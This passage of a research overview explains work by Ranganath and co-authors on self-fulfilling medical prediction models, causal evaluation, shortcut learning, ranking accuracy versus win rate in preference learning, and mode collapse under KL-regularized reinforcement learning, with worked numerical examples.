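| Both groups treated | 50 | 30 | 62.5% | 58.3% | 0.60 |
| Treatment withheld from A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the two shares. Twenty more people have died, yet the model separates the groups better than before. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

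van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out with Ranganath when this happens. Their own example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiation. A clinic that reserves radiotherapy for those with the longest expected survival therefore treats the patients who gain least from it. The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid intensive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

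The paper proves that if a hospital gives a treatment only to patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. This is true however good the model was to begin with. In simulations with realistic settings, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

Conversely, a model that helps patients can look worse once it is in use. Suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B die without treatment, and the hospital uses the model to start treating group A. If deaths in group A fall to 30%, the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50. The model now looks no better than chance because the treatment it prompted has prevented 20 deaths per 100 patients in group A. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance and stopped treating group A, those deaths would resume.

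Checking calibration does not distinguish harmful models from helpful ones. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 50% risk, half have the outcome. In the first example, a calibration check would detect a change, because the model still predicts 50% for group A and 70% die. But a model that saves lives also becomes miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either the patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed.

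These proofs cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and they do not establish how often such harm occurs in practice. They do show that accuracy after deployment is the wrong measure to rely on. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focused on that accuracy.

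### What causal evaluation adds

A hospital needs to know whether patients do better when doctors have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomized trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and not others. The COVID-19 trial randomized patients instead, so the same doctors could see scores for some patients and not for others. Major and colleagues suggested that doctors may have learned from the visible scores to recognize low-risk patients themselves. If so, the patients with hidden scores may also have benefited, which would make any effect harder to detect.

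Researchers can also build a model that predicts the outcome under each possible treatment. For group A, it would predict a 50% risk of death with treatment and 70% without, which would be a clear reason to treat them. But the hospital in the example had treated everyone, so no algorithm could learn the 70% from its records. Estimating a treatment's effect from records requires that similar patients received different treatments. It also requires data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the records alone cannot confirm that nothing is missing.

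In lung cancer, a patient's overall fitness can affect both treatment and outcome, but researchers do not have the treating doctor's impression of it. In 2022 van Amsterdam, Ranganath and others published PROTECT, a method that reconstructs fitness from recorded stand-ins such as a performance score. They applied it to 504 patients who had received chemotherapy and radiation either together or one after the other. Conventional adjustments seemed to overestimate the effect of the treatment, and the team found PROTECT's estimates more credible. The method still needs assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to fitness, but these are weaker than the untestable assumption they replace.

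Timing makes the problem harder because doctors must choose whether to start a treatment now or wait for the next scan, and patients come in at irregular intervals. Earlier methods either cut time into fixed steps or ignored the effect of timing. In *Time After Time*, Wald, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that estimates the effect of a policy, a rule for what to do and when. It learns a Q-function, which gives the expected outcome if doctors take a certain action now and follow the policy afterwards. It does this by finding the earliest point at which the policy would have departed from what the doctors did. The method was accurate in experiments on survival times and tumour growth, but it relies on the same kinds of assumptions as other estimates from records.

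Errors are easier to catch in antibody design than in clinical prediction, because a laboratory can make a proposed antibody and measure how well it binds to its target. In *Distilling Causal Signals for One-Shot Directed Evolution of Antibodies* (Mahajan, Tagasovska et al., 2026), Ranganath and a team from Genentech trained a model on pairs of related antibodies, one of which binds more strongly than the other. Comparing close relatives helps to isolate the changes that improve binding. Given a single new antibody, the model proposes stronger-binding variants without any data on the target.

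## How training objectives produce shortcuts, ranking errors and mode collapse

Training adjusts a model to improve a single number, its objective. In several papers since 2021, Ranganath and his co-authors have argued that some failures that look like problems with the data come partly from the choice of objective. They first studied classifiers, then language models and other generative models.

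### Removing a known nuisance

The mark that the scanner leaves on its X-rays in the earlier example is a *nuisance*, the source of a spurious correlation. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; published at ICLR 2022) introduced nuisance-randomized distillation (NURD), which breaks this correlation before the model can learn from it.

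NURD can do this by giving some images more weight. In the example, 90 of every 100 images from the first hospital show pneumonia, compared with half of all images. Each image's weight is the overall frequency of its label divided by the label's frequency among images with the same nuisance. A pneumonia image from this hospital gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a healthy one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 pneumonia images and the 10 healthy ones then each have a total weight of 50, so the mark no longer predicts the label.

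Reweighting is not enough when a feature depends on both the disease and the nuisance. Suppose pneumonia makes an image 1 unit brighter and the first hospital's scanner makes it 2 units darker. In the reweighted data, brighter images are more likely to show pneumonia, so a model trained on them will use brightness to predict it. But if nearly all pneumonia patients go to the first hospital and nearly all healthy people go to the second, the pneumonia images are darker on average, and the model gets them wrong.

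NURD therefore also looks for a summary of the image such that, on the reweighted data, knowing the nuisance would not improve a prediction made from the summary. Puli and colleagues proved that a model built on such a summary does at least as well as one that ignores the image, no matter how the link between nuisance and label changes. The most informative of these summaries performs best under every such change.

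In the experiments, 90% of the training images followed one pattern and 90% of the test images followed the opposite pattern. On photographs of birds, where the background was the nuisance, NURD raised test accuracy from 66% to 83%. A model trained on balanced data reached 90%. On chest X-rays from two collections, where the border of the image was the nuisance, accuracy rose from 37% to 61%, a large gain, though random guessing would get 50%.

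The method needs someone to identify a nuisance, and the border shows only part of a scanner's effect on an image. The guarantees also assume that nothing else changes between training and use. A follow-up, *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), cautioned that models trained under statistical constraints like these may still do badly on new data because of difficulties in optimization and generalization.

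### Why training favours the shortcut

Sometimes a shortcut is the best way to fit the training data. In one of the NURD experiments, a digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time and its colour 90% of the time, so a model that ignored colour would have had a higher training loss. In many tasks, however, the stable feature fully determines the label. A bird's body identifies its type regardless of the background, yet models still rely on the background.

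In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied shortcut learning by training a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the team reversed the shortcut's relationship to the label. It could have scored 100% by using only the input that always equalled the label.

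The cause is the usual objective, log-loss, which depends on each example's *margin*. The margin is the model's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so a large margin means the model is confidently right. Log-loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. Their direction approaches that of the *max-margin* solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

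An invented example shows why this favours the shortcut. Suppose the cloudy patches in an X-ray give an input of size 1 and the more conspicuous scanner mark gives one of size 10. Both point to the correct label, except in one training image where the mark is misleading. That image also has a speck of noise of size 10 that appears in no other image. There are two obvious ways to give every image a margin of 1:

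- Use only the patches, with a weight of 1. The sum of squares is 1.
- Put a weight of 0.1 on the mark, which leaves the odd image at −1, and a weight of 0.2 on the speck, which brings it up to 1. The sum of squares is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Relying on the mark and memorizing the speck requires a squared weight norm 20 times smaller. The max-margin solution is a mixture that gets about 95% of an ordinary image's margin from the mark. A new image with a misleading mark won't have the speck, so the model will misclassify it.

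Puli and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability in their linear task if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise inputs, and fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut. The proof also covers models with fewer parameters than examples, although researchers often blame shortcuts on having more.

The team's remedy, *margin control*, changes the loss so that it falls until the margin reaches a chosen value and then rises, which pushes all examples towards that value. In the linear task, every example contains noise, so weights that fit the exceptions shift all the other margins by random amounts. When there are fewer inputs than examples, only the stable feature can make the margins equal.

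The team tested four such losses on standard image and text datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the researchers had no shortcut labels, either for training or for choosing settings. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast are older methods that train one model to find the likely exceptions and then train a second.

| Method | Hair colour in portraits | Birds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
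| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Margin control (range of four losses) | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

These are averages over only two runs, but margin control was ahead on every dataset and took no longer than ordinary training. Ordinary training achieved part of the gain when tuned with shortcut labels, reaching 72.8% on the portraits. Its accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and Puli and colleagues think high values of these settings also keep margins from growing. The theory is weaker for large neural networks, which can equalize the margins in many ways, including some that use the shortcut.

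### Ranking errors in preference learning

Preference learning starts from a *reference model*, usually a language model that can already follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answer in a pair people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model while staying close to the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

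Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often trained models give the better answer in each pair a higher probability, as one would expect them to. Most of the tuned models they tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, had a *ranking accuracy* below 60% on common datasets.

Perfect training would do much better. The optimum of either method multiplies the reference model's odds for an answer by (α/(1−α))^(1/β), where α is the share of people who prefer that answer and β is the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours the worse answer by 20 to 1, 70% of people prefer the better one, and β is 0.1. The optimum then favours the better answer by about 240 to 1. Real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the typical ranking accuracy that this formula predicts.

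With DPO, much of the gap comes from what the loss measures. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(β × m), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here m is how far training has shifted the log odds towards the better answer, compared with the reference model. At the start m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the reference model gives the worse answer about 20 times the probability of the better one, a log-odds gap of 3, the order flips only when m passes 3. With β = 0.1, the loss at that point is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554, so it can fall by a fifth while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. If the gap is 10, the loss has to fall below 0.313 before the order flips.

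The DPO loss also falls by the same amount when training shifts a pair that was already in the right order. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped by the time it reached its lowest validation loss. Two other models behaved similarly, but all three used the same dataset.

Training data can also cause shortcuts. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed how DPO learns superficial features such as length. If the preferred answers in the training data are longer on average, their simplified model learns to favour length, and more data of the same kind does not help. They recommend adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in the superficial feature. Their proof relies on a linear approximation that is most accurate near the start of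 training.

### Judging methods by win rate

A model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still write badly. For example, it might give the better answer a probability of two in a million, the worse one a probability of one in a million, and gibberish the rest. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argued in *Preference learning made easy* that researchers should instead judge models by *win rate*, the probability that people prefer the model's answer to one from a chosen opponent.

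They set two requirements for a measure based only on preference data. If the model and its opponent each have one possible answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. In general, the score must also weight each prompt and answer by how often it occurs. They proved that the only measures that meet both requirements are win rate and variants of it that rescale each preference probability before averaging. Ranking accuracy fails because it gives full weight to answers that the model may almost never produce.

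This means the 2024 finding of ranking accuracies below 60% does not show that the models' answers are bad. Chen and colleagues had already said they did not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Their explanation of why DPO seldom reverses a model's ranking of a pair still holds. Zhang and Ranganath add that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate either, so developers should not use the loss to decide when to stop training.

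The simplest method, fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers alone, limits how much the model can improve. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, half are bad, and people always prefer a good one to a bad one. A good answer beats a random answer 75% of the time, and a bad answer does so 25% of the time, so three-quarters of the preferred answers are good. A model that perfectly imitates the preferred answers beats the original 62.5% of the time, while a model that always gives a good answer would win 75% of the time.

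RLHF optimizes a form of win rate, but in the experiments it did worse than the theory predicts. On one dataset, RLHF models beat the original model 55% to 70% of the time, depending on β. When the researchers replaced the learned reward with the exact preferences of the model that judged the answers, the range fell to 42% to 55%. How well the optimizer reduced the training loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective or β did. These results come from one fairly small model, and the judge was also a model.

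Zhang and Ranganath point out that optimizing win rate with a KL penalty is a form of black box variational inference, a subject of Ranganath's earlier work. They suggest borrowing its methods for reducing noise.

Win rate does not reward variety. It is an average over the model's answers, so a model can always reach the maximum by giving one best answer to each prompt.

### Why regularized training loses variety

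Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to the reference model, and many expect this to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper that Ranganath co-wrote and that appeared at ICLR in 2026, examined what the penalized objective actually aims for. With R(y) as the reward for an answer y, training maximizes

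J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over the model's distribution π, where π_ref is the reference model. Define a target distribution

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. When this is substituted into J, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G).

Z does not depend on π, so the best possible model is G itself. Other researchers had already derived this target, and GX-Chen and colleagues worked out what it means for variety.

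Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 9% and 1%, and the remaining 90% goes to wrong answers with a reward of 0. The target depends on β as follows:

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.96% | 10.00% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | practically 0% |

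Lowering β removes the wrong answers, but the correct ones stay at 9 to 1 because their equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. When rewards differ, a low β greatly amplifies the difference. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other.

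The remedy, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target gives all good answers the same probability. It takes the good answer that the reference model considers most likely, the anchor z, and gives every answer above a quality threshold the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

In the example with β = 0.1, the rare answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, about 0.22, and the target becomes 50% for each correct answer. The change takes two lines of pseudocode, but it makes the quality of the reward more important, because the reference model no longer makes strange answers less likely when the reward function scores them too highly.

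The team first trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

On open-ended chat, a separate reward model scored MARA at 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, and two standard algorithms at 1.28 and 1.32. The number of distinct answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 or 4.6, but the smaller gain is within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

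In simulated drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than an established method for the same number of evaluations, but its molecules were not consistently more varied in overall structure.

### How far the objective explains collapse

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse. An exponential is never zero, so every answer possible under the reference model remains possible under the target.

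The mathematics is right, but the definition of collapse is very weak. A good answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues instead require all high-reward answers to have a high probability, which is closer to what users of these models need.

The title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is too strong. If the rewards are equal and the reference model is balanced, the target distribution is balanced too. According to the conference abstract, common settings only "tend to" concentrate the target on one high-reward region.

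The target also doesn't fully explain the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, because it preserves the reference model's ratio between correct answers, while most runs dropped one answer altogether. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer a possible reason in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that when training maximizes the average reward, the push an answer receives is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average.

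In the example above, the average reward starts at 0.1, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.9. The common one gets a push of 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the rare one gets 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The ratio between their probabilities therefore grows beyond 9 to 1, although the pushes weaken as the wrong answers disappear.

Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they consider collapse unavoidable under the original objective, whatever the regularization. But when β is small, the penalty is weak, and training may eliminate an answer long before it gets near the optimum.

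Their remedy divides each reward by the answer's frequency in a batch, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. An answer with half the reward of another would appear half as often, whereas MARA would make the two equally likely if both passed the threshold. On a grid with four equally good regions, standard training converged on one and their method found all four. Counting frequencies only helps when answers repeat. If every answer in a batch is unique, as with long texts, the method divides all the rewards by the same number. MARA avoids this because it uses the reference model's probabilities, but it treats two phrasings of the same idea as different answers.

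### Statements on AI safety

In a short passage on safety in their 2024 ranking paper, Chen, Ranganath and five co-authors wrote that it is hard to make language models follow even the preferences they were trained on. They warned that poor rankings could cause harmful feedback loops when models judge other models or help improve themselves, and they called for more reliable ways to measure whether preference learning has worked. The passage takes no position on AI regulation.
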